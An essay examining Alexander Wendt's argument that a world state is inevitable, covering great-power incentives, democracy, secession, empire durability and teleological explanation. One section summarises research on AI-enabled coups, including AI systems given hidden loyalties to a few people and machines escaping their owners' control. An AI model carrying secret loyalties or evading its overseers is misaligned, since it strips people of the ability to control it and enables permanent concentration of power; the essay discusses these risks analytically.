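Wendt regards great powers as probably the greatest obstacle to a world state. Small states and individuals have little to lose by making the strong answer to a common authority, and he calls them the main engine of the process. A great power is safer, can treat weaker states much as it likes, and protects its wealth by controlling immigration. Wendt uses the political scientist Lloyd Gruber's term "go it alone power" for this freedom to do without others. In a lecture at Macalester College, reported by Zach Selke in the student newspaper, Wendt told Americans that superpowers would find the theory hardest to accept because they have the most to lose.

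Wendt answered in 2003 that the great powers' position will get worse as destructive weapons spread to small powers and dissatisfied groups. Small and middle-sized states can also combine into new great powers, which then balance against the old ones and may start new arms races. Great powers would have to choose between growing threats and a world in which others have no reason to threaten them. Wendt thinks a rational great power should clearly choose the second.

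Wendt gives weapons a larger role in this step than his general view would suggest. In an undated interview with the website Science 2.0, he called the struggle for recognition the most important driver of world state formation and technology a subsidiary one. But great powers already receive plenty of recognition, so in the 2003 article they act mostly out of fear.

It is also not obvious that fear would lead states to give up sovereignty. Waltz thought that nuclear weapons had changed how some states protect themselves but had not changed the anarchy among states.

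### Concession, repression or disarmament

A great power facing dangerous weaker actors can concede what they want, but it can also attack them or try to keep the weapons out of their hands. Let *T* be the harm they would do if it did nothing. Suppose that repression costs *R* and leaves a fraction *r* of the threat in place, while joining a world state costs *S* in lost freedom of action and leaves a fraction *s*. Joining is the better choice when

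*S* + *sT* < *R* + *rT*.

If joining costs more than repression, it must also remove more of the threat for a growing threat to make it worthwhile, so *s* must be smaller than *r*. In another invented example, *S* = 60, *R* = 20 and *s* = 0.3. If repression leaves half the threat, joining becomes worthwhile once *T* passes 200. If repression leaves only 35% of it, *T* has to pass 800.

The attacks of 2001 are the clearest case so far of a weak actor hurting a superpower, and the United States did not respond with concessions. As Korab-Karpowicz recounts, its National Security Strategy of September 2002 called for pre-emptive action against hostile states and terrorist groups, and declared that the United States would act alone if necessary. The United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003. He argues that this affirmed American sovereignty against other states, the opposite of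 the effect Wendt expected the spread of weapons to have. Wendt could reply that he was writing about the long run and that both wars were far more costly than their planners expected. But after the wars, the United States became more reluctant to occupy countries without becoming more willing to place its forces under a common authority.

Disarming the weak is an older policy. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows five states to keep nuclear weapons for the time being, obliges them to negotiate on disarmament, and forbids all other members to acquire any. When diplomacy seems to be failing, states sometimes use force, as Israel did against an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and the United States and Israel did against Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. A great power that expects a weak opponent to become dangerous has a reason to strike early, while striking still carries little risk. The prospect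 of weapons spreading can therefore lead great powers to repress weak opponents well before those opponents have weapons that could force a concession.

Both sides might do better with a bargain in which the weak give up their weapons and the strong guarantee them safety and standing. But this creates a commitment problem, because the strong may not keep their side once the weak have disarmed. Libya abandoned its nuclear programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea publicly cited Libya as a reason to keep its own weapons. Wendt could rightly say that only a world state can enforce such a bargain, but that also means great powers and their opponents cannot use the bargain to create a world state.

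Some opponents would not be satisfied with equality anyway. In the Hiram talk, Wendt described al-Qaeda's campaign as a defence of Islamic civilisation against Western encroachment, and so as a kind of struggle for recognition. Burns, his opponent that day, objects in *What's Wrong With a World State* (2015) that scholars who follow Hegel find a desire for recognition in whatever Islamists say. He cites a 2005 speech in which Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, declared war on democracy and condemned religious toleration and trial by jury. Zarqawi would also have opposed a world state that guaranteed everyone equal standing, and people like him keep *s* high in the inequality above.

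### The argument from democracy

By the time of the Hiram talk, Wendt no longer relied on the spread of weapons to explain the last step. He conceded that nobody could force the United States to join a world state. His new argument starts from a "cosmopolitan peace", in which liberal democracy has spread everywhere and states do not want to kill each other's citizens but keep the right to do so. Kant and Fukuyama would see this as the end of history. Wendt thinks such a world would still be unstable, because liberal democracy and territorial sovereignty rest on contradictory principles. He now calls the moral case for a world state "essential to the explanatory story".

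Liberalism holds that all human beings have the same basic rights, whatever the circumstances of their birth, including the right to live in peace if they are hurting nobody. Wendt asks his audience to imagine that gangs have taken over part of Cleveland or Columbus and that the army retakes it, killing hundreds of innocent residents. Those in charge would face serious consequences. Thousands of Iraqis died after the American invasion, many of them just as innocent, and their families had no redress.

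He makes a similar argument about freedom of movement. Americans would never accept controls on travel within their country, yet border controls give a child born in Bangladesh far worse prospects than one born in the United States. This argument supports more than the minimal world state Wendt describes, because a world state that opened every border would take away one of the powers its members value most.

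Democracy adds the principle that people affected by power should have a say in how it is used. Canadians, for example, live with the results of American decisions but cannot vote on them. Wendt rejects the objection that a people is a free association that owes a vote only to its members. Somebody first has to decide who the members are, he argues, and no vote can settle this fairly if it leaves out people who will have to live with the result. A group alone on a desert island might avoid this problem, but the boundaries of actual countries come from ethnicity, language and historical accident. He concludes that everyone on Earth should have a say in how to divide up the world, even if people then choose to live separately. On this argument, liberal democrats designing the world from scratch would not give 190 governments a private right to kill.

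The moral argument is stronger than the prediction Wendt bases on it. Governments can tolerate a contradiction for a long time. The United States declared in 1776 that all men are created equal but kept slavery until 1865, and ending it took a civil war. Wendt also assumes that democracy will become universal first. China and Russia are not democracies, and their governments would care little about being accused of betraying liberal principles.

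Democracies could also reduce the contradiction without giving up their armies. They could compensate foreign victims, or let an international court try their soldiers and leaders for war crimes. Britain and France accepted such trials by joining the International Criminal Court, and both keep their nuclear weapons. They can still leave the court, as Wendt would point out, but the remaining contradiction is smaller and there is less pressure to resolve it.

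To explain why Americans would go further, Wendt returns to Hegel's master, who cannot get real recognition by force. He argues that if Americans want the respect of others, they must make themselves vulnerable to them by joining a world state. But many countries already have the respect of foreigners without sharing an army with them, so joining a world state can hardly be the only way to earn it.

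### Burns's reply

Burns says the evidence does not support Wendt's claim of inevitability, but he sets that question aside to argue that nobody should want a world state. He believes people learn honesty, courage and a sense of duty from particular communities they love, beginning with the family and extending to the nation. A world state could train people but not educate them in this sense, because it would treat deep loyalties as a threat to peace. He recalls Winston Churchill's appeal to the British in June 1940 to make the coming battle their "finest hour", and says nobody would have such an hour again in a world without enemies.

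He also denies that technology answers Kant's objection, because better communications let a government reach distant people without making them a community, and make it easier to rule them without their consent. He thinks a state whose purpose was to guarantee equal recognition would have to police disrespect in private life, and he points to British and Canadian laws against inciting hatred as an early sign of this. National differences would survive only in harmless forms, about as important as flavours of ice cream.

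Much of this applies to a far more intrusive state than the one Wendt describes. Burns has reason to doubt that Wendt's state would stay so limited, since Wendt's own principles already extend to immigration. Burns is less convincing on killing. He says Wendt opposes taking life even in legitimate self-defence, but Wendt limits the right to life to people who are hurting nobody, and he wants the world state to command armed force. Burns never says whom a government should answer to when it kills innocent foreigners.

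Burns's view of his own country, however, casts doubt on Wendt's prediction. Wendt ended his talk by saying that Americans would have to choose between a nationalist identity and a liberal one, and would eventually choose "their better half". Burns rejects this division. He holds that the nation-state gave people the means to liberty and equality, so a citizen who defends its independence is defending liberal politics and need not feel like a hypocrite. Wendt's last step depends on most citizens of powerful democracies coming to feel that such a defense is hypocritical.

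## Whether a world state would hold together

A world state can be the end-state of world politics only if it lasts. If each one eventually broke up, history would alternate between world states and anarchy. Wendt asks whether the system has a "fixed-point attractor", where it settles, or a "periodic attractor", where it cycles. He argues only that nothing inside a world state would make its collapse necessary. A shock from outside the political system could still destroy it.

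### Kant's three doubts

Kant doubted that a world state could work because of distance, sovereignty and despotism. Modern technology largely removes the problem of distance, and Wendt addresses sovereignty with his account of why great powers would give it up. He still has to rule out the kind of cycle Kant described in *Perpetual Peace*, in which laws lose their vigour as a government's territory grows, and a "soulless despotism" destroys "the seed of good" before collapsing into anarchy.

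Wendt replies that a despotic world government would be an empire, so its subjects would go on struggling for recognition. He thinks a world state that recognised everyone as an equal is unlikely to be despotic. It is more likely, in his view, to have a "democratic deficit", because each person would have so little influence among billions. Large democracies already have this problem and reduce it by electing representatives and leaving many decisions to local government. Wendt adds that sovereign states can kill foreigners without answering to them, and asks whether that is also despotism.

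The reply is partly a matter of definition, because a government that treats everyone as an equal is not a despotism. But it might become one, and Bo Fang argues in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (2024) that this possibility was Kant's real worry. Kant called a government despotic when the ruler both makes the laws and carries them out, and so treats the public will as a private one. He thought citizens could restrain this tendency by discussing and criticising the government in public.

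Fang argues that a world state would weaken that check in two ways. First, its decisions would be so remote and abstract that most people would lose interest in them. Fang cites research in which political participation falls as communities grow. Second, a world state would have no rivals and so would not face the danger of war. Kant believed that this danger moderates despots, because a strong state needs wealth and people produce little of it without some freedom. Technology would not solve either problem, since rulers have more motive than ordinary citizens to exploit it.

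Pauline Kleingeld, however, thinks Kant objected only to creating a world state by violence, and Arthur Ripstein takes his remark about soulless despotism as a rejection of colonialism. A population's size alone is also a poor guide to its political participation. About 66% of India's voters took part in its 2024 general election, compared with 51% in the European Parliament election that year, although India has three times as many people as the European Union.

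Deudney sees the absence of rivals as an advantage. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* cites his point that leaders use foreign threats to justify conscription, heavy taxes, martial law and the suppression of dissent, which a world government could not plausibly do. Rivals can both restrain a government and give it an excuse for repression. Competition with the West helped persuade Gorbachev to loosen controls at home, while North Korea's rulers have used the American threat to justify theirs for seventy years. A world government would lose both the restraint and the excuse, but it could still look for enemies at home, as Stalin did.

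### Secession and nationalism

A world state would have the right and the means to stop its members from leaving, which no system of sovereign states has. Wendt counts this in its favour but does not rely on it. Existing states have broken up despite using force, and recognition given under threat is worth little to whoever receives it, so the members would have to want to stay.

Wendt takes the growth in the number of states as evidence for his theory, although nationalism seems to show that a world state would not hold together. The United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 193 today, largely because colonies became independent. In 1945 most people lived in empires that did not recognise them as full subjects, and they struggled until they won self-determination. Now that they have their own states, they can join larger institutions by consent, which makes those institutions more stable.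 Wendt accepts that more states may still appear, and says that a world state will be possible only if it embraces nationalism instead of suppressing it.

If both unions and break-ups support the theory, it is hard to see what would count against it. A fairer test is whether nations with equal standing still want to leave, and some do. Britain had a full vote in the European Union, and a veto over many of its most important decisions, but left in 2020. In Scotland's 2014 referendum, 45% voted to leave the United Kingdom, where Scots have the same rights as everyone else. These voters wanted to govern themselves, and equal membership of a larger state does not provide that. Wendt's world state would interfere less than either union, because it would need to control only organised violence. British complaints about immigration and European law would not have arisen under it.

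A more serious problem is that some members would be very strong. Wendt expects a world state to treat violent challenges as crime, much as countries do. Police can usually arrest criminals because the criminals are weaker. But Wendt allows national armies to do the world state's enforcement, so a member as powerful as the United States or China could rebel with its forces intact. The world state could disarm its largest members, but that would require a far stronger centre than Wendt suggests. If it left them armed, it would depend on their consent, which is the weakness he finds in collective security.

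### A self without an outsider

Wendt's theory of recognition creates a puzzle. He holds that a self depends on recognition by an other, and that a world state would be a kind of self. But a world state would include everyone, so no outsider could recognise it unless humanity met extraterrestrials.

Wendt's first answer is that a world state and its members could recognise each other, as governments and citizens do today, because individuals and nations would remain distinct from the state. He concedes that existing states also define themselves against foreigners, so he adds that a world state could define itself against its own past. Germany, for example, forms part of its identity by contrast with the Nazi state, and a world state would do the same with the age of anarchy. Wendt admits that the past cannot literally recognise anyone, but thinks that contrast with it could serve the same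 function.

The second answer is weaker than the first. Germany has neighbours to define itself against as well as its past, so its example does not show that a past alone is enough. Memories also fade. After three centuries of peace, nuclear war would be as distant to a world state's citizens as the War of the Spanish Succession is to people today.

Abizadeh (2005), in *Does Collective Identity Presuppose an Other?*, denies that there is a puzzle to solve. Even if individuals need others in order to become selves, he argues, it is a fallacy of composition to infer that groups need other groups. A singer needs someone to sing harmony with, but a choir does not need a second choir. Abizadeh thinks the mistake looks plausible because people confuse internal sovereignty, which is supreme authority over those inside a state, with external sovereignty, which is independence from those outside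 it. Modern states have both, and nationalism ties national identity to them, but a state could have the first without the second. A world state would, because there would be no one outside it. He makes the same criticism of Schmitt, who held that politics presupposes an enemy.

This removes a logical objection to a global identity, but Abizadeh accepts that such an identity may face many other obstacles. Tajfel's schoolboys divided into "us" and "them" over paintings, and people in a world state might also divide themselves without needing to. McKeil, who studies visions of a global political community, argues that even a dominant power could not sustain such a community without a compelling story of shared identity that few people contest. The Roman and Han empires, which he discusses, thought of themselves as controlling the whole world, but both had dangerous neighbours and so never had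 to hold together without outsiders.

### Must a world empire fall?

Wendt expects an empire to fall because its subjects will resist. His account of recognition addresses whether they will want to resist, but he says much less about whether they will succeed.

Foreign allies and foreign wars have often helped subject peoples against their rulers. France fought on the side of the American colonists, and Indian troops helped Bangladesh win independence in 1971. Spain's colonies in the Americas began to break away after Napoleon invaded Spain in 1808, and the Second World War left the European empires much less able to hold their colonies. Rebels against a world empire would have no foreign ally, no safe territory across a border, and no foreign war to distract their rulers. The fall of past empires is therefore weak evidence that a world empire would fall.

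The economist Bryan Caplan makes a similar point about totalitarian governments, which try to control almost every part of their subjects' lives. In a post on Econlib (2005), he notes that the main ones did not last long. Germany's ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years, and repression in the Soviet Union and China eased after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan suspects that this was luck, not something in the nature of such regimes. A totalitarian regime can last if it finds successors who believe in it. But it falls behind unless it lets them learn from freer countries, and what they learn there can destroy their belief. A world government would have no freer country to compete with.

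In his chapter *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), he estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand (he repeats this figure on Econlib, 2008). He lowers the estimate to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25% if only one country remains. He says these are guesses, but the difference between them shows how much he relies on outside competition.

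Wendt could answer that a regime might last a thousand years and still fall. Any constant yearly risk of falling, however small, eventually brings a regime down. If the risk is 1% a year, the regime has a 37% chance of lasting a century and about 1 chance in 23,000 of lasting a millennium. But the risk may shrink if a government becomes better at controlling its people. If it starts at 1% a year and halves every 50 years, the government has nearly an even chance of never falling. Wendt therefore needs to show both that people will always want to resist and that resistance will keep a reasonable chance of success.

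### Enforcers who cannot refuse

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and every ruler has had to worry that those people might refuse. In October 1989, East German security forces in Leipzig let about 70,000 demonstrators march, and the government collapsed within weeks. Refusal does not always save a protest. In Beijing that spring, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters, but the authorities imprisoned him and other commanders carried out the order.

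Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), describe two ways in which dependence on soldiers and police restrains governments. A government cannot antagonise its soldiers and police too much, or badly harm the people they come from, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders. AI could weaken both restraints by replacing them in these roles, and could help a government predict unrest and stop it before it becomes dangerous.

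*AI-enabled coups*, a summary by the research group Forethought, describes three ways AI could help a few people seize power. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to themselves, someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or a small group could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Any of these could turn a just world state into an empire. The change might be permanent, because the new rulers would not need soldiers who could later desert them.

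AI could also solve the problem of succession. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI able to do everything people can do would make it possible to preserve a set of goals almost indefinitely. Human institutions drift because their members die and their successors interpret the rules differently. A digital system can store its goals without errors, keep many copies in different places, and check them against one another. The three conclude that an institution built on such systems could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if it had enough power to defeat its rivals. They claim only that this would be technically feasible.

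William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that if one country or coalition became much stronger than the rest of the world combined, it could become a world government in practice. Such a government would have no competitors, and it could secure the loyalty of AI supporters more easily than that of people, so its constitution might last for an extremely long time. The same methods could preserve a good constitution with equal rights, which would make Wendt's world state more stable than he imagined.

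But they also threaten his conclusion. Suppose that a just world state runs a small risk of capture each year, while an empire with loyal machines runs no risk of overthrow. The world state would eventually be captured, and the resulting empire would be permanent. The system would therefore settle in the empire, which would be the end-state by Wendt's own definition.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues the opposite, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. It gives three reasons:

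- AI crosses borders, so no government can fully shut out what others develop.
- Machines do not feel the loyalty or fear that keep people obedient, and they may develop in ways that their owners can neither predict nor punish.
- Automation leaves many citizens redundant and disaffected.

The first reason would not apply to a world empire, which would have no foreign governments to worry about. The third would not necessarily help the empire's opponents, because people without work may have more reason to rebel but can no longer threaten to strike. The second reason is the strongest, because a ruler who replaces soldiers with machines exchanges the risk of mutiny for the risk that the machines will not do as he intended. Machines that escaped his control could bring the empire down, but a government of equals would not necessarily replace it.

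AI systems can enable repression without being very accurate or advanced. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems in different kinds of regime and finds that features which enable authoritarian rule also appear in democracies. These include heavy reliance on automation, centralised data, links between civilian and military systems, and gaps in oversight. A democratic world state might therefore develop many of these features for ordinary administrative reasons, long before anyone tried to use them for repression.

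### Deudney's world republic

The powers that let a world state stop a secession also help it to crush a justified revolt. Deudney tries to avoid this problem by never giving one body that much power. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he argues that people need protection from both anarchy and despotism, and proposes a world republic based on the American founders' idea of dividing and restraining power. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* describes this republic as small, decentralised and liberal.

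Deudney calls this kind of mutual restraint without a ruler "negarchy". His main example is the United States between 1787 and 1861. The states kept their own militias, the federal army was small, and the constitution split authority between several bodies, so neither the federal government nor any single state could easily dominate the others.

Americans had never settled whether a state could leave the union, and when eleven tried to, the dispute was decided by a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. This supports Wendt's belief that an order without a final authority is unstable. But the union had lasted for more than seventy years, and it broke up over slavery, which denied recognition to millions of people. A world republic without such a division might do better.

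Divided power would also make a takeover harder. If each member controlled its own forces, whether human or automated, a conspirator would have to capture many separate systems whose owners were watching one another. But members could also use those forces to resist legitimate decisions or attack each other. Deudney accepts more risk of war than Wendt does in return for less risk of permanent despotism. That tradeoff looks better the more AI helps a central government rule without its people's cooperation.

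### The case for many states

Other critics oppose any world government and would keep separate states. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, which favours globalisation, argues that people harmed by a world government could not escape by moving elsewhere. About three million people left East Germany before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961, escaping the regime and embarrassing it. The essay adds that voters already know little about national politics and would know even less about a world government's.

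The argument about escape is strongest where it concerns tyranny, because nobody could move beyond the reach of a despotic world state's central government. For ordinary disagreements, Wendt's world state might make moving easier than it is today, when most people who want to leave a bad government cannot get permission to live under a better one. Its provinces could have different laws and, if it followed his liberal principles, open borders.

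David Wiens defends sovereign states on the grounds that countries develop successfully when their rulers depend on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues fear automation for a similar reason. Wiens argues that international redistribution can weaken rulers' dependence on their citizens by providing another source of money, and that arrangements that weaken sovereignty, such as humanitarian intervention, can also weaken it. But sovereignty does not guarantee this dependence, since rulers who live on oil revenue also have little need of their citizens' consent.

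Trying to create a world government might do great harm, even if the result were desirable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this objection to Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Caplan similarly warns that exaggerated fears of catastrophe could persuade people to unite under a government worse than the dangers they wanted to avoid.

Keeping many states also has risks. If the yearly chance of nuclear war were 0.1%, the chance of at least one in a thousand years would be 63%, well above Caplan's 25% for lasting totalitarianism in a world with one country. But humanity might recover from some nuclear wars, while a totalitarian world government would be designed to prevent recovery. Anyone who thinks such a government could last for millions of years has good reason to prefer the dangers of anarchy and to resist the world state that Wendt expects.

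## What "inevitable" means, and what it leaves to choice

Resisting a world state makes sense only if people can prevent one. Wendt's 2003 article makes a weaker claim than its title, which implies that they cannot. He argues that the international system will end in a world state unless an outside shock prevents it, much as a puppy that survives will become a dog. He concedes in a footnote that teleological systems do not always complete their development, since an asteroid, a plague or an ecological collapse could stop a world state from forming. He also leaves capitalism out of the theory because it only makes a world state "'more' inevitable", which suggests that he does not use the word to mean certain.

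### How an end can explain a process

Philosophers call explanations of this kind teleological, after the Greek word for an end or goal. Wendt goes back to Aristotle, who thought a full explanation needs four kinds of cause. A house exists because of the builders' labour (the efficient cause), the bricks and mortar (the material cause), the blueprint (the formal cause) and the purpose of the people building it (the final cause). Since the seventeenth century, most scientists have tried to explain things by efficient causes alone. Wendt observes that social scientists of almost every school treat calling a theory "teleological" as a decisive criticism.

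Wendt argues that states and people will bring about a world state by pursuing their own goals, chiefly recognition, even if none of them intends it. His explanation combines their interactions with each other, the constraints the system places on them, and an end-state toward which the system develops.

The interaction from below is self-organisation, in which many local decisions produce order without central direction. Wendt's example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of a white neighbourhood whose families differ in how many black neighbours they will accept. A few white families leave when the first black family arrives, and more leave after the second, until none remain, although almost none objected to an integrated neighbourhood. Each departure makes the next more likely, which is positive feedback. Negative feedback preserves an existing order, as when states balance against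 a rising power.

Wendt calls the constraints from above boundary conditions. In an embryo, they include its DNA. In world politics, they are anarchy and the rules of the prevailing culture, such as the Lockean rule against conquest. They exclude some behaviour but leave states many ways to comply.

Constraints tend to keep a system as it is, and feedback can change it but does not determine the direction of change. Wendt adds that the end-state provides this direction, and he thinks instability keeps the system moving towards it. When events among the parts threaten the system, it acquires a further constraint, which restores order for a while. Wendt calls this temporary order a local attractor. New problems then arise under the new rules, and the process repeats until the rules no longer produce problems they cannot contain. He describes this as "running to stand still". His five stages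 apply the idea to world politics, with sovereignty, the ban on war and the duty of mutual aid as successive constraints.

Wendt says that the boundary conditions, rather than the end-state itself, generate the outcome, so his argument does not require the future to cause the present. Similarly, a marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl will come to rest at the bottom because of gravity and the shape of the bowl, which are there from the start. One can predict this without tracing the marble's path.

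This defence raises the question of what the end-state adds. In *To the Pacific?*, a review of a collection of essays on Wendt, Keeley points out that boundary conditions must exist before the effects they cause. He doubts that the argument is really teleological, since one could restate it as probabilities that the system will move from one condition to another. Wendt thinks that an account of an embryo's growth would be incomplete without the adult. It would be harder to follow, but it is difficult to name anything about a puppy's growth that the adult dog explains and the puppy's DNA, cells and surroundings do not. Calling the world state a final cause therefore gives no extra reason to expect one.

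### One world and many embryos

Biologists appeal to ends, or goals, in two kinds of explanation. An evolutionary explanation looks at the history of a population. For example, zebras have stripes because camouflaged zebras survived more often. A developmental explanation looks at how a single organism matures. Wendt chooses the developmental kind because there is only one international system.

The comparison with an embryo also fails here. People know what a puppy will become because they have watched many puppies grow up, but nobody has watched another system of states develop. Embryos develop reliably because each one inherits its DNA from ancestors that all lived long enough to reproduce, so natural selection has removed most of the genetic programmes that fail. No such selection has acted on worlds, because there was never a population of them in which those that formed world states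 left more descendants.

Even with this advantage, many embryos die. In humans, perhaps half never reach birth, and Keeley complains that Wendt's comparison ignores these deaths. Wendt does address a related objection, that if organisms have an end-state it must be death. He replies that a dead system is no longer a system, so death cannot be its end-state. This clarifies his definition, but it does not show that a world state is more likely than a catastrophe.

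A catastrophe could also come from within the system. A nuclear war would result from the arms competition that is supposed to drive states together, whereas Wendt's examples suggest accidents that befall an otherwise healthy system. In that respect, the system would be like an embryo that produced more poison as it grew, which might not survive even if its genetic programme were clear.

### What certainty would require

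Keeley's suggestion to think in terms of probabilities makes it easier to see what inevitability demands. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration, and none of them is an estimate. Suppose that in every century of anarchy there is a 10% chance that a world state forms, and that it then lasts for ever. The chance that one has formed after *n* centuries is

1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>,

which is 65% after 10 centuries and 90% after 22. The chance keeps approaching 100%, so a world state is inevitable in this model even though no particular century is likely to produce it. Wendt's guess of 100 to 200 years requires a much faster process. For even odds of a world state within 200 years, the chance would have to be about 29% a century.

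A world state can be inevitable even if there are setbacks along the way. Wendt claims that two steps forward will eventually make up for any step back, but inevitability requires less than that. Suppose the system starts as a society of states, the second of his five stages, and must advance three times to reach the fifth. In each century it has a 20% chance of moving up one stage and some chance of moving down one. It cannot fall below the first stage or leave the fifth.

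| Chance of a setback per century | Average wait for a world state |
|---|---|
| 0% | 15 centuries |
| 10% | 26 centuries |
| 20% | 45 centuries |
| 40% | 125 centuries |

Even when setbacks are twice as likely as advances, a world state always forms eventually, though it takes 12,500 years on average. This certainty rests on the assumptions that nothing can undo the last stage and that the system never loses the chance to reach it.

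If a world state can break up, for any of the reasons in the previous section, the first assumption fails. If the chance of unification were 10% per century and the chance of break-up 20%, anarchy would last ten centuries on average and a world state five, so the world would be unified a third of the time in the long run. A world state would still be bound to exist at some point, but it would not be an end-state, because the system would not stay there. Keeley asks why the system should not oscillate in this way.

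The other assumption fails if something else can end the process first. Suppose that a world state would be permanent, but that each century of anarchy also carries a 5% chance of destruction from which humanity never recovers. The probability that the world state comes first is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.05),

or two thirds. Waiting longer does not improve the odds, because in the other third of cases there is nobody left to wait. More destructive weapons might make states readier to unite, as Wendt expects, but if they doubled both chances the probability would remain two thirds.

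A permanent empire would prevent a world state as surely as destruction would. Keeley compares the world state to a black hole and warns that a "neutron star" might capture the system on the way. If there were also a 5% chance per century of a permanent empire forming, the probability of reaching Wendt's world state would fall to one half.

The chance of unification might also shrink over time. If it is 10% in the first century and halves every century after that, the chances for all future centuries add up to 20%, and the probability that a world state ever forms is about 19%. If the chance falls more slowly, to a half, a third and then a quarter of its starting value, and so on, a world state is certain in principle. But it takes about 530 centuries to reach even odds and about five billion centuries to reach 90%, so a forecast can be mathematically certain without being informative about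 any future people could care about.

Wendt's earlier work gives a reason to expect the chance of unification to decline somewhat over time. In 1999 he argued that the more deeply states have absorbed a culture of anarchy, the harder they find it to change. Keeley infers that a deeply rooted culture might have to weaken before another could replace it, and he finds no basis in Wendt's book for assuming that the replacement would be friendlier. For the chance of unification not to fall, the increasing harm from war would have to outweigh the growing difficulty of changing the culture.

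By the same arithmetic, waiting is a poor test of the forecast. If a world state has a 10% chance of forming each century, there is a 35% chance that none will form in a thousand years. Keeley concludes that the argument cannot be refuted even in principle, since its defenders can always ask for more time. That is true of the forecast alone, but scholars can still test the mechanisms behind it, and Wendt proposes looking for evidence in history and computer simulations.

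### Shannon's objection and Wendt's reply

The best-known complaint about the 2003 article is that Wendt betrayed his own school, constructivism. The political scientist Shannon makes it in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005), which begins with the American saying that nothing is certain but death and taxes. Shannon accepts that death is beyond the power of free will and social construction, but thinks very little else is. Wendt had spent years arguing that people make the institutions they live under, and he was now arguing that one of those institutions, a world state, was inevitable.

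Shannon objects that Wendt relies on agency, people's capacity to choose what they do, while also neglecting it. The theory needs people to demand recognition and governments to decide to grant it, yet the outcome is supposed to be the same whatever they decide. Shannon does not attack teleology as a philosophical method, but he thinks talk of an inevitable world state distracts from a more useful debate about the choices and conditions that could make one possible.

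Wendt replied in the same issue of the journal, in *Agency, Teleology and the World State*, to Shannon's charge that teleology "conceptually denies" agency and undermines it in practice. He argued that teleological thinking makes people aware that their everyday actions help or hinder the eventual outcome, gives them hope that a world state will one day exist, and supports the belief that collectives, like individuals, can decide their own fate. The hope and the belief may be good for people, but they are not evidence that the theory is true.

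Wendt gives a better answer in the original article, where he argues that states choose among many paths and so remain responsible for how people live and die along the way. If Shannon means that a predictable outcome leaves no room for choice, he is wrong. Every driver in a large city is free to stay at home, yet anyone can predict the morning rush hour.

But rush hour is predictable because it happens every working day and involves thousands of drivers, whose individual decisions largely cancel out. World politics has only a few great powers and one history. If the leader of one of them refuses to join a world state, there are too few similar leaders to offset the refusal. Rush hour also depends on people continuing to have jobs to go to, and it almost vanished in many cities in the spring of 2020. Similarly, Wendt can say that people's choices will lead to a world state only if he can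 show that their motives will last and keep outweighing their reasons to stay apart.

Governments that expect a world state can also organise to prevent it, whereas drivers do not organise to prevent rush hour. Wendt considers two effects that belief in his theory might have. People might redefine their interests to fit the coming world state, which would bring it closer. Or they might use the theory to justify forcing history along, even by war, and he names Nazism and Bolshevism as examples of where such faith has led. He does not discuss the possibility that the belief could make a world state less likely. A great power convinced that it would eventually lose its sovereignty to international courts and joint forces might refuse to take part in them now.

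Wendt draws the opposite lesson for foreign policy. He argues that if a world state is coming, governments should accept international law, take part in shared institutions and "get the best deal" they can while the rules are still forming. He adds that this applies only if the world state is not too distant to matter for policy. His theory does not predict timing, so the advice depends on his guess of 100 to 200 years. In the five-stage illustration above, a government that gave up advantages now for a better position in a world state could be thousands of years early.

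*The character to the constructivism of Putin’s rhetoric*, a paper presented at the British International Studies Association's conference in June 2024, uses the English philosopher Michael Oakeshott's account of the modern state to interpret what Vladimir Putin has said about world order since June 2021. It treats his speeches as part of a narrative of a world state and argues that "intentionality", meaning that particular people are aiming at that end, explains the narrative's direction better than Wendt's inevitability does.

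This changes the forecast a good deal, because people can abandon a purpose, fail at it or pursue it against others with a different one. Putin's idea of a political association reaching beyond Russia's borders is unlikely to resemble a state that recognises everyone as an equal. Wendt himself has moved some way towards explaining the outcome by intentions. In the Hiram talk, he argued that a world state will come partly because of its moral appeal, so the forecast now depends partly on what people can be persuaded to want. That brings him closer to Shannon's view that a world state is possible under certain conditions.

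The form of explanation does not settle which end the system will reach, either. P2P Foundation's *Panarchy Is What We Make Of It*, a blog post that began as a response to Wendt in 2004, offers a "teleonomic" theory of world politics. Biologists use that word for behaviour that serves an end because of a built-in programme, without conscious purpose. The post keeps the idea that the system has its own logic, but replaces the logic of anarchy with a "logic of panarchy" and concludes that a world state is not inevitable. Readers have to choose between such theories by examining the motives and pressures each assumes.

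### Does anarchy have a logic?

Wendt's own words support Shannon's charge of betrayal. In the 1992 article, Wendt wrote that there is no "logic" of anarchy apart from the practices that create one set of identities and interests instead of another. But in 2003 he wrote that "the logic of anarchy leads to its own demise".

Part of the conflict is only apparent. The 1992 article denied only that anarchy by itself makes states selfish and suspicious, and in 2003 Wendt added the desire for recognition and the arms competition. A permissive cause such as anarchy can contribute to a definite result when other causes drive states toward it, just as an unlocked door allows a room to empty when everyone inside wants to leave. On this reading, the two statements are compatible, and "the logic of anarchy" is a misleading name for the combined effect of anarchy, recognition and weapons.

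Wendt's explanation of the arms competition is harder to reconcile with his 1992 article. In 2003 he argued that anarchy drives the competition by creating a security dilemma, but in 1992 he had argued that states create that dilemma by the way they treat each other. If he was right in 1992, anarchy produces arms races only among states that already distrust one another.

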